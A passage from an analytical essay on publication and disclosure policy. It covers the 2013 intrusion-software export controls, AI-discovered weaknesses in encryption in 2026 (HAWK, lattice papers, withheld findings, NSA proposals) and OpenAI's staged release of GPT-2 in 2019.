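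American officials publicly defended their cryptography policy by pointing to terrorists, drug dealers and pedophiles. Diffie and Landau counter that most American interception targeted other countries, many of them friendly, which was awkward for officials to admit. The criminals were real, but a debate about them could not settle whether the NSA should be able to read French diplomatic messages. The focus on criminals also hurt the NSA, because policies designed for police work, with a court order for each suspect, did not provide the broad surveillance the agency wanted.

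A more useful analysis would have asked who would lose access to which messages, whether those targets could get encryption elsewhere, and how much Americans depended on the same products. That dependence grew as the United States went from having little commercial data to protect in 1975 to having an economy that ran on computers in 2000. Controls that were defensible at the start therefore did the country increasing harm.

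### The 2013 rules on intrusion software

Governments later tried to control tools for breaking into computers, where it seemed much clearer who the attacker was. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that agree on a common list of goods to control, replaced the Western allies' Cold War export committee in 1996. In 2013 its members added to the list systems for creating and operating "intrusion software", programs that secretly get past a computer's protections. Their main concern was companies that sold spyware to repressive governments.

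The definition described what the software does, and defenders do many of the same things. Someone who tests a bank's security breaks into its computers with permission, and someone who reports a flaw often sends the vendor a working attack to prove the flaw exists. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) recounts the complaint that the controls hindered researchers who shared flaws across borders and companies that ran international bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. A researcher who wanted to warn a foreign vendor privately might have needed an export license. The controls had the same exemption for public information that complicated the redaction of the bird flu papers. Publishing the attack for everyone, including criminals, could therefore have been legally simpler than sending it only to the people who could fix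 the flaw.

Researchers, bug bounty companies and large software vendors protested the controls between 2015 and 2017. The United States declined to adopt them as written, and in 2017 the members narrowed them to exempt information shared to disclose flaws or respond to attacks.

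## AI-found weaknesses in encryption in 2026: published, delayed or withheld

The intrusion-software rules mostly hindered researchers reporting mistakes in programs. In 2026 AI companies began to find flaws in the mathematics of encryption. A programmer can fix a mistake in one program, but a flaw in an encryption method affects every program that uses it, even those written without mistakes. Often the only remedy is to replace the method, which can take years. This makes these flaws more like the one behind Blaze's master-key attack than like ordinary software bugs.

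In July 2026 Anthropic published a complete attack on HAWK, an experimental method for signing digital messages. In November it published papers on the mathematics behind the newest encryption standards, after giving outside cryptographers two weeks to study them. In December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found weaknesses in encryption now in use, and said they would keep their methods secret.

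All three disclosures came while governments and companies were already replacing much of the world's encryption. Quantum computers use quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary computers, and a large enough one could break RSA and most other public-key systems in use. Nobody has built one that large. The replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, are designed to resist such machines. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chooses them through public competitions. Two of its standards are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures.

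### HAWK, published in full

A digital signature lets a browser check that a website is genuine. In 2022 NIST asked cryptographers for more signature methods that could withstand a quantum computer, and in May 2026 it advanced HAWK and eight other candidates to the third round (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency. NIST thought its main challenge was that cryptographers did not yet understand its fairly new security assumptions well enough (*Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*, 2026, a thread on the agency's mailing list).

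HAWK uses a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Its designers start with an orderly lattice and disguise it, and an attacker has to work out how the disguised lattice matches the original. In 2025, van Gent and Pulles showed in *HAWK* that knowing a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make this much easier, by their calculation halving the number of bits of security. Nobody knew how to find such a symmetry, so HAWK remained safe, but readers of the paper now knew what to look for.

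Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic had not released to the public, found a weakness in encryption. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that read the literature, tested ideas and exchanged messages. One agent rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, and another worked out how to use it. The person supervising them knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. The process took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

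Straznickas and Weis's *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* reduces the problem of recovering a HAWK key to one in a lattice with about half as many dimensions. For a small practice version of HAWK, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million, and a program recovered a key in a few hours. For HAWK-512, a size intended for real use, the estimated work fell from 2^150 steps to 2^108, which is still more than any computer could carry out. Doubling the size of the keys would have restored the lost security, but HAWK would then have lost the efficiency that justified it.

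Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies to the US government and to companies. On July 28 it published the paper with working code and announced the result on NIST's mailing list. A cryptographer confirmed it within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement, according to the Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026). The designers had known about the attack for weeks, so the 17 hours are a poor measure of how long they needed to evaluate it.

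This was an easy case for publication. HAWK had no users, so publishing the attack exposed nobody, and finding flaws at this stage is the purpose of the competition. Keeping the attack secret could have exposed many people later, if NIST had made HAWK a standard and someone else had then found the symmetry.

There is also some evidence that other researchers could have found the attack independently. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says that three or four earlier attacks by other researchers came very close, and van Gent thinks only one modest step was missing (Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026)). A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. If that person had already heard that an attack existed, this evidence is weaker, but it still suggests that a specialist needed little more than a hint.

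The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) writes in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* that the attack applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before and used no new kind of mathematics. If Green is right, any group with a comparable model may be able to find similar flaws wherever the published literature already contains most of an attack. The $100,000 would be a small obstacle for a government or a large criminal group.

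Green also points out that people can check the HAWK attack by running it. A second result that Anthropic published the same day was much harder to check. AES is the most widely used cipher, and the result improved an attack on a weakened form of it that has seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The attack would still require the target to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, so nobody can try it. Anthropic reports that the model took a week to find the improvement and that two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident in it. Publishing such a result lets experts around the world look for mistakes, whereas a laboratory that keeps it secret has to find enough competent reviewers it trusts.

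Anthropic ended its July announcement by asking what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that immediately affected systems in use. It thought academia, government and industry would all need to help answer the question.

### The lattice papers, published after a short delay

Anthropic's November papers were about lattices more generally. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make them more efficient than unstructured lattices but may also give an attacker more to exploit.

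On November 16, Anthropic privately sent its results to several cryptographers in a new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Anthropic published the papers on November 30, and CIRG released its evaluation, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the same day. The most prominent result was a way for a quantum computer to solve certain structured-lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time, which means that the work required grows much more slowly with the size of the lattice than cryptographers had expected.

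An attack can be faster in this sense but slower at every size people use. As an invented example, suppose an old attack on a lattice of size n takes 2^n steps and a new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²).

| Size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 steps | 2^1,280 steps |
| 65,536 | 2^65,536 steps | 2^5,120 steps |

The new attack is far better at the larger size and far worse at the smaller one. Anthropic's result is similar. CIRG estimates that even 2^1,000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The best earlier attacks are already impractical, and the new one requires vastly more computation. The new attack also gains its advantage as components grow, whereas these standards increase security by adding components of size 256 rather than enlarging each one.

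Anthropic found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice system with ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its results strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices.

The panel advised continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. But it expects the attack to improve, and nobody yet knows whether the improvements will threaten the standards. CIRG therefore recommends using the highest security level an application can support, combining methods based on different mathematics, and building systems so that engineers can swap methods quickly. It also wants NIST to standardize more alternatives.

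Publication seems right here too. The attack needs a quantum computer that doesn't exist, and cryptographers should know how far the attack can improve before the world commits to these standards for decades. The main danger was that organizations would misread the papers and postpone replacing their older, weaker encryption. The private period gave experts time to work out what the result meant, so their advice could appear with it.

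The arrangement didn't prevent a scare. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) recounts that *Nature* speculated on November 26 about a potentially devastating breakthrough. A cryptic social media post then directed people to CIRG's new website, which listed eminent cryptographers and promised a statement. Many people took the group's existence as a sign of disaster. Organizers of private reviews have to expect such alarm, because outsiders can learn that experts are meeting without learning what they have concluded.

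### Weaknesses in encryption now in use

On December 2, three US agencies (the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use." According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agencies said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat." The same day, the NSA urged the operators and suppliers of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography.

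Both messages can be true, because the first is about what attackers can do now and the second is about how long it takes to replace encryption. Spies can also record encrypted messages today and decrypt them later. The words "and widespread" do not rule out a threat to a few valuable targets. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If the report is right, few attackers could afford that.

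In its accompanying guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that the government had never approved for these networks, including some that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. It didn't say that anyone had weakened them. It also suggested RSA with longer, 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that couldn't yet be upgraded. Readers could not tell whether the NSA was hinting at the weakness or enforcing its usual rules.

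On December 3 Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice papers. He would not say which methods it affected or whether an attack would need a quantum computer. The British agency had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and said people generally need not worry about their bank accounts (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

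Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and they don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

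This is an unusual form of coordinated disclosure, because the public received the warning and the remedy but not the name of the affected system.

### Why the cases called for different decisions

| | HAWK | Lattice papers | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| System in use | No | Yes, increasingly | Yes |
| Known attack | Practical only on a small practice version | Needs an impossibly large quantum computer | Details secret |
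| Replacement | Other candidates | Few standard alternatives | NIST's post-quantum standards |
| Time to replace | None needed | Years, if it becomes necessary | Months to years |
| First outsiders told | Designers and others | Several cryptographers | US government |
| Attack published | July 28 | November 30 | No |

The official timetables show how slowly some organizations expect to move. A presidential order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum methods. The most valuable systems must use these methods for agreeing on keys by 2030 and for signatures by 2031, as Matishak and Martin report. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to move by the end of 2030 and kept that date after the December warning, though Whitehouse stressed that it was not optional.

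Some organizations can move much faster. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to convert their own systems and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. About 70 percent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, according to Whitehouse, and automatic updates will bring it to many more users. Equipment that needs new hardware will probably take the longest. Operators also have to switch off the old methods, or attackers may exploit them as the FREAK attack exploited export-grade keys.

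Secrecy about the December findings is much easier to justify because a replacement exists. A bank can install ML-KEM without knowing what is wrong with its present encryption, whereas owners of master-keyed buildings had no ready replacement. Officials can therefore tell everyone to switch without explaining the attack to more than a few people.

The earlier model of exposure gives a rough idea of what this gains. Suppose everyone replaces the weak system over the next 48 months, or until about the end of 2030, and targets remain exposed until then. Publishing the attack would expose them for all 48 months. If officials only issue a warning, and attackers have a 0.9 probability of finding the weakness at a random moment in that period, the average exposure is 0.9 × 24, or about 22 months.

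A vague warning may be less persuasive than a published attack. If people took 72 months to act on it, the average exposure would be about 32 months, still less than with publication. But if attackers also found the weakness almost at once, the average would rise to 0.9 × 72, or about 65 months, and publishing would be better. The timing of the attackers' discovery therefore matters as much as its likelihood, and so does whether people act on a warning they can't check.

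Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that others could do so soon. This evidence is limited, because the joint statement doesn't say that the companies found the same weakness, and both used models that outsiders don't have. By some estimates, Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, according to a source quoted by Reuters in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). That lead is short compared with the four years that the replacement takes.

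Even so, a rival intelligence service that found the weakness would probably use it sparingly and keep it secret. Publication would let any group with enough computing power use the method while much of the world's equipment still depended on the old encryption. That is a good reason to withhold the method for now, but it would be much weaker if the attack turned out to need little computing power or if someone began using it widely.

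Secrecy has drawbacks for defenders. An organization with thousands of old systems can't tell which ones to replace first. Engineers who can't replace a system don't know how much it would help to use longer keys. Independent cryptographers can't check the findings for mistakes, as they could with HAWK. Whitehouse vouched for the discovery, but the joint statement mentions no outside review like the one CIRG gave the lattice papers.

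Attackers also learn from the warning that a weakness exists, that it is mathematical, and that an AI model can find it. The companies probably kept the discovery dates secret because attackers might infer from them which models could find the weakness and how much effort they needed. The announcement was still worth making, because few organizations would hurry to replace encryption they believed to be sound.

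A plan for eventual publication would make the secrecy easier to accept. The Microsoft-led team that withheld its data on DNA screening wrote rules for releasing material once the danger had passed. Anthropic and OpenAI have announced no such rules. They could promise, for example, to publish once certain critical systems had moved to different encryption, or sooner if someone else revealed the attack.

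### The NSA's proposals

The NSA is considering restricting the search for new weaknesses, a much larger step than withholding a result. According to Reuters' sources, the proposals would require people in the AI industry to hold US security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, limit how far commercial customers could use AI to find weaknesses, and give the NSA a first look at significant results. Geo News reports that Reuters couldn't determine whether the government intends these as formal rules, or who would enforce them.

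According to the same sources, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused AI-powered research on cryptography at the NSA's request. VandeHei also reports the request but says it is unclear whether all three companies complied. The talks had begun in the summer. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the companies' work.

The best argument for pausing the research is that spies could steal an attack even if the company that found it decided not to publish it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports a large role for the government. He calls code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and says officials are right to decide "who sees what when."

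Opponents reply that a pause stops only the researchers who comply with it. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," the security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, predicting that foreign companies would do the research instead. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that major companies and independent experts also argue that research controls would harm national security. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. If Chinese laboratories are working on the same problems and really are 90 days behind, that delay would equal most of the American lead.

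Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that disclosure requires care but opposes slowing research. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that people should trust an encryption method because it has survived serious attempts to break it. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, and so has a commercial interest in public confidence in the field. The HAWK case still supports the argument, because an AI model found the flaw before anyone depended on the scheme. A ban on such research would have left the flaw for someone else to find later.

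Theft remains a risk despite Goldwasser's distinction, because a company that keeps searching but stops publishing accumulates secrets worth stealing. Better security for the results would address this risk with less damage to defense than a general halt. The companies say they have tightened their security, but outsiders cannot judge whether it could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

Of the three proposals, requiring clearances looks the most harmful. American AI companies employ many foreign experts, and one of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work. Two of HAWK's main designers trained or work at Leiden, so a strict rule might have required Anthropic to get permission before warning them. The controls on intrusion software raised the same problem.

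Limits on how customers use AI models are easier to defend if they are narrow. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening safeguards against using their models to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Such a limit would still let people test candidates like HAWK, where a discovery harms nobody. But people who defend a widely used method also need to know whether it is weak, and they ask a model much the same questions as an attacker would. Vetted access for known researchers could help, although it would favor people at established institutions.

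Giving the NSA a first look has some precedent in the voluntary review of cryptography papers that began in 1981. The agency has expertise that few others can match, and it can warn the operators of secret networks. It also intercepts foreign communications, so it may sometimes benefit from an unrepaired weakness. No public evidence suggests that the NSA delayed the December warning for this reason, and VandeHei reports that the agency issued it sooner than even the companies expected. But a rule that gives the NSA the first look should also limit how long it can withhold a result from the people who could fix the problem.

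### Waiting, and who should know in the meantime

Journalists and commentators frightened people in November by speculating before the experts had finished, and Knodel argues that in some cases "responsible communication means waiting to communicate." That advice fits the lattice papers well. Independent cryptographers examined the evidence during a two-week wait, and the public could then read both the papers and the assessment.

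It offers less support for keeping the December findings secret with no announced end date. The people known to have the details work for a few companies and government agencies. Everyone else, including most of the engineers who must replace the encryption, has to trust them about how serious the problem is. Those companies sell the models that find such weaknesses, and the NSA has an interest in reading other people's messages. This is a reason to want an outside check, though it doesn't show that any of them have misled anyone.

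The secrecy may extend beyond encryption. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but approves of how officials handled the encryption findings. Competent officials may well make good decisions in private, but without some record of those decisions, outsiders can't learn from the officials' mistakes or tell whether they hold all companies to the same standard.

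A group like CIRG could review the withheld findings under a confidentiality agreement. It would check the mathematics, advise on which systems to replace first and say publicly whether it agreed with the official account of the danger. CIRG has already asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems withstood the attacks and how much effort they spent on each. Information about failed attacks would help defenders decide which systems to trust. The group would have to be small because each additional reviewer increases the chance of a leak. It should still include cryptographers from more than one country, since people everywhere use the same encryption.

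## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, wrote in *OpenAI*, an open letter in the online AI magazine The Gradient, that no AI laboratory had refused to release its work in the name of safety before. People who might be fooled by GPT-2's writing had nothing to switch to in the meantime, whereas in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI could keep their attacks on encryption secret while people switched to stronger methods.

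### The model and its four releases

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. The model could continue an opening sentence with a page or more of fairly coherent prose, although it made odd mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but could do badly on technical ones.

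OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 for misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam. Anyone could already write a fake product review, but a program could write thousands of them cheaply. OpenAI therefore published a paper and a small version of the model, and kept back the full model, the training data and the training code. It knew that other groups could rebuild GPT-2, but hoped that fewer would do so at first and that researchers would use the time to discuss what such systems might do. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

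In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted staged release in May, and by November it had published four sizes of the model, measured by the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Also published |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Paper and code for generating text |
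| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples of text from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Technical report and a model-sharing agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

From May, OpenAI also gave selected partners restricted access to the larger versions before their public release. Four research organizations studied how readers reacted to the generated text, how extremists might use the model, what biases it had and how well software could detect its output.

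### What OpenAI and its partners measured

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In August, OpenAI reported that 72 percent of one group judged the stories credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked some of the samples, as a propagandist might, so the result reflects a human and a model working together. OpenAI said such findings made it more cautious.

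Cornell then compared the model sizes. On a ten-point scale, readers gave text from the 355-million-parameter model an average credibility score of 6.07, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI cited the small difference between the two larger models, 0.19 points, as a reason to release the full model in November.

This is reasoning about marginal risk. When a developer releases a model in stages and compares each version only with the one before, each increase in risk can look small even when the total is large. The scores also don't measure how much editing the larger model saves a propagandist, although OpenAI's original worry was about producing text at scale.

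In the laboratory, OpenAI's program detected about 95 percent of the full model's text, but the company thought this too low for a detector used alone. It had estimated in August that a practical system might need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate.

For example, suppose a website receives a million articles, 10,000 of them machine-written, and its detector correctly classifies 95 percent of each kind. It flags 9,500 machine-written articles and 49,500 human-written ones, so about five in six of the flagged articles were written by people. At 99.9 percent accuracy, it flags 9,990 machine-written articles and 990 human-written ones.

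OpenAI also found that text from larger models was harder to detect, and that detection became less accurate after someone fine-tuned a model (trained it further on chosen material).

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that fine-tuning could also make GPT-2 produce propaganda. Their versions generated white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts. Outside the laboratory, OpenAI saw some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but "no strong evidence of misuse so far." This was mildly reassuring at best, because OpenAI had not yet published its full model and acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

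### Was the danger overstated?

Zhang thought nobody could directly misuse any of the samples OpenAI had published. In the best-known one, about a herd of English-speaking unicorns, the animals had one horn in one sentence and four in the next. The absurd subject also hid the model's mistakes, because readers couldn't tell an error from a joke.

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, gives evidence on the other side. It describes Grover, a model as large as GPT-2 built to write fake news. The team had Grover rewrite articles from known propaganda sites, using the same headlines and other details. Three people rated each article, with 100 articles in each category. Grover's propaganda scored an average of 2.42 out of 3 for trustworthiness, compared with 2.19 for the originals, although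 its imitations of ordinary news were rated lower than the real articles.

Zellers still considered the immediate danger small, because propaganda has to stay on message and people would have had to do a lot of work to make either model do that. The critics seem to have been mostly right about GPT-2 itself. The better defense of OpenAI is in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which argues that developers must get used to considering misuse before release because AI will become more powerful. That is a good reason to practice on a fairly harmless model, but developers can do so without describing the model as dangerous.

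Other critics doubted OpenAI's motives. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, creator of the programming library Keras, called the decision an irresponsible publicity stunt. The Next Web quoted Matt Gardner's complaint that journalists had seen the large model while no researchers Gardner knew of had. Four days before Gardner's complaint, Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, had written that part of the idea was to start a conversation about how to assess such risks and who should do it.

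Outsiders can't determine OpenAI's motives. Gardner's complaint has merit whatever they were, because researchers could have tested whether the model was dangerous and most journalists could not. The partnerships that began in May partly addressed this complaint.

### How easy it was to copy

The day after the announcement, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that reproducing the model would cost about $50,000 for a month of rented computing, and perhaps twice that with trial and error. He expected that another organization would need at least a couple of months to do it.

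Soon after the August release, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models before published a full-size copy of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) estimates that the computing, which Google provided, cost about $50,000, and reports results similar to the original's on most tests. The students wanted to show that delaying release was pointless if so many people could do the same.

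Their success is good evidence about independent discovery, but they had help from Grover's published code, which they adapted with few changes to its settings. GPT-2 was easy to copy partly because other researchers were still publishing their methods, so the argument that secrecy was futile depended on that openness.

Several groups that could have published a copy chose not to. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes how an undergraduate in Munich rebuilt the model and planned to release it on July 1 unless someone gave a convincing reason not to, but later decided against it. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had released a full-size version. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, and the Grover team had also adopted staged releases. This restraint lasted about six months and, as the unilateralist's curse predicts, a single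 dissenting group, the Brown students, was enough to end it.

Clark (2024) suspects in *Import AI 375* that fewer people would have replicated GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply released it, because fewer would have wanted to prove the company wrong.

### Did defenders need the model?

Zellers and colleagues argued that a strong generator is also the best detector of its own text. They trained several detectors on 5,000 Grover articles and tested them on 8,000 others, half written by people and half by machine. The best detector built on another model was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for one built on Grover. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers adds that Grover could recognize news written by GPT-2 with 96 percent accuracy without having trained on any.

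These results show that defenders benefit from a strong model, but not that everyone should have it. Zellers's team published the smaller versions of Grover and at first gave the largest only to researchers who applied, more than 30 teams. This helped many defenders without making the model available to every spammer. Zellers disliked the arrangement because checking applicants took time and the team had set the rules alone, but those are problems with how access was administered.

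Defenders can also do a lot with a model's output alone. In May OpenAI published about 250,000 samples from each size of GPT-2, including the sizes it was withholding, so that researchers could train detectors. Researchers still needed the model itself to study fine-tuned versions, which a serious propagandist would probably use.

Detectors can also help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that when the Grover team used its detector to discard the articles that the detector recognized, the remaining articles were harder to catch unless the detector was trained on many of them. OpenAI acknowledged the same problem when it published its own detector in November.

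### Arguments borrowed from software security

Both sides borrowed from software security. OpenAI called its decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using an older term for coordinated disclosure. Howard compared an unannounced release to a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers can use before anyone has prepared for it. Zellers cited the practice of studying an attack to defend against it. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing. Richard Socher of Salesforce had criticized OpenAI, arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team released one, he said that the models were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness, as in information security.

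The comparison fails because the flaw lay in how people read, rather than in anyone's code. GPT-2 exploited the habit of assuming that a person wrote a fluent piece of text and meant it. As with the faked voice of the chief executive, no vendor can patch this habit, and people can't simply drop it, because they need it to talk to one another. Gokaslan's one month makes sense for a programmer fixing a known bug, but neither that period nor OpenAI's nine months has any particular relation to how long the public would need to change how it reads.

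Public awareness was the nearest thing to a patch, and Zhang thought it would be enough. Stalin could erase enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later made such changes easy, and society coped because everyone knew about Photoshop. Zhang contrasted "deceptive" technologies like Photoshop, which lose power when people know about them, with "destructive" ones like nuclear weapons, which do not.

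Readers know that anyone can write a lie, and many judge a text by its source rather than its style, so a forged newspaper article does little damage if nobody trusts the website that carries it. But this awareness works less well when people rely on how many others seem to have written something. A shopper reading 400 favorable reviews, or an official counting letters from the public, assumes that many people wrote them. Even if the shopper knows that a machine could have written all the reviews, she still can't tell which ones are real. Shevlane and Dafoe add that constant suspicion is tiring and can make people distrust true information as well.

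### What the delay bought

Delaying the full GPT-2 model postponed the public's exposure to misuse but did little to shorten it. Coordinated disclosure delays publication so that someone can fix the flaw, but nobody was preparing a fix for GPT-2. Readers were about as easy to fool in November as in February, and OpenAI released its imperfect detector together with the full model.

The months of delay had some value. Researchers at Cornell and Middlebury produced evidence on a question about which OpenAI had at first mostly speculated. Zellers and colleagues credit the staged release with drawing attention to machine-written disinformation. OpenAI also learned how hard it is for laboratories to discuss unreleased systems with one another, since it often didn't know whom to approach and the conversations touched on company secrets.

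The stages would have mattered more if people had misused the smaller versions, because OpenAI could then have withheld the larger ones. In August it said that misuse of the 774-million-parameter model, or a finding from one of its partners, might change its plans. By November other developers had released larger models, but OpenAI still published the full version to complete what it called "a test case of a full staged release process."

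A longer delay would have achieved little, because the cost of reproducing GPT-2 was falling so fast. Clark started from a rough figure of $100,000 in 2019 and calculated that training a similar model would cost at most about $500 by 2024. That year, the programmer Andrej Karpathy published instructions for training the smallest version of GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20, according to Willison (2024).

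### How the forecast turned out

Clark helped write the original warning and revisited it five years later. All the misuses on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better systems released much later, and they had done less harm than OpenAI expected. The most disruptive use, which OpenAI had not listed, was filling the internet with low-grade text to make money. Most of the people doing this did not want to deceive anyone about politics.

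Clark also thinks OpenAI imagined the wrong attacker. Its researchers had asked what a malicious version of OpenAI would do, but few organizations had comparable skill. Misuse spread after companies built interfaces that anyone could use, such as ChatGPT. This weakens the arguments on both sides in 2019. The Brown students showed that capable people could copy GPT-2, but the people who later flooded websites with text were not going to train a model. Withholding the weights didn't stop many of them either, since most would have needed a convenient tool to use them.

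Clark's judgment is informed, but it is one person's view from 2024, and text generators have improved a great deal since then. If machine-written propaganda becomes much more effective, OpenAI will have correctly predicted the danger but expected it too early. A forecast with the wrong date is still a poor basis for a publication decision, because a nine-month delay can only help with a danger that arrives within roughly nine months.

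In 2025 OpenAI distanced itself from the decision. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company's approach to GPT-2 as "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power. It attributes that caution to an old belief that human-level AI would arrive in a sudden leap and that developers therefore had to rehearse for it.

Miles Brundage, who helped plan the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, called this a rewriting of history. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that none of the caution depended on expecting a leap. In Brundage's view, OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned, which the company now recommends under the name "iterative deployment."

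The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. They give misuse, uncertainty and the need for publication norms as reasons, and don't mention a sudden leap. But Brundage makes the release sound more planned than it was, since OpenAI first described the stages in May. Brundage's larger worry was that OpenAI was setting a standard under which developers keep releasing models unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. GPT-2's harmlessness can't justify such a standard, because it shows only that one forecast was wrong, at a time when a mistake in either direction would have done little harm.

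### Publication norms after GPT-2

OpenAI hoped that its experiment would lead to shared rules. In 2019 it began working with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and research groups, on questions that scientists should ask before they publish. In 2021 the Partnership recommended that researchers discuss the likely consequences of their work in their papers, that laboratories consider those consequences earlier in a project, and that conferences make them part of peer review.

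In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering harmful effects as well as good ones. A year later it replaced the separate statement with a question about broader impact in a checklist that authors complete when they submit.

Authors write an impact statement after the work is finished, a defect it shares with the 2011 review of the bird flu papers. The statement also concerns the paper, whereas the dispute over GPT-2 was about the model's weights. Zellers had proposed that reviewers vote on whether a team should publish a potentially dangerous model, but the idea never caught on, and developers continued to decide for themselves.

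*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommended staged release, but that no standard existed for how long the stages should last. It also describes how a leak can cut the process short. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the weights, and someone leaked them 12 days later. Useful research on a model's social effects usually takes at least weeks or months. OpenAI had avoided a leak with GPT-2, even though it gave several partners early access. Later developers who kept their strongest models behind a hosted service had to protect weights that far more people wanted to steal.

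## Open and restricted releases of stronger models since 2023

AI developers decided largely alone what to release until October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order that gave the most powerful systems the legal name "dual-use foundation models". A foundation model is trained on data broad enough that people can adapt it to many tasks. The order required companies to tell the government when they were training a dual-use model, how they were protecting its weights and how it performed in safety tests, but it did not prohibit them from releasing the model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

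### From dangerous uses to computing power

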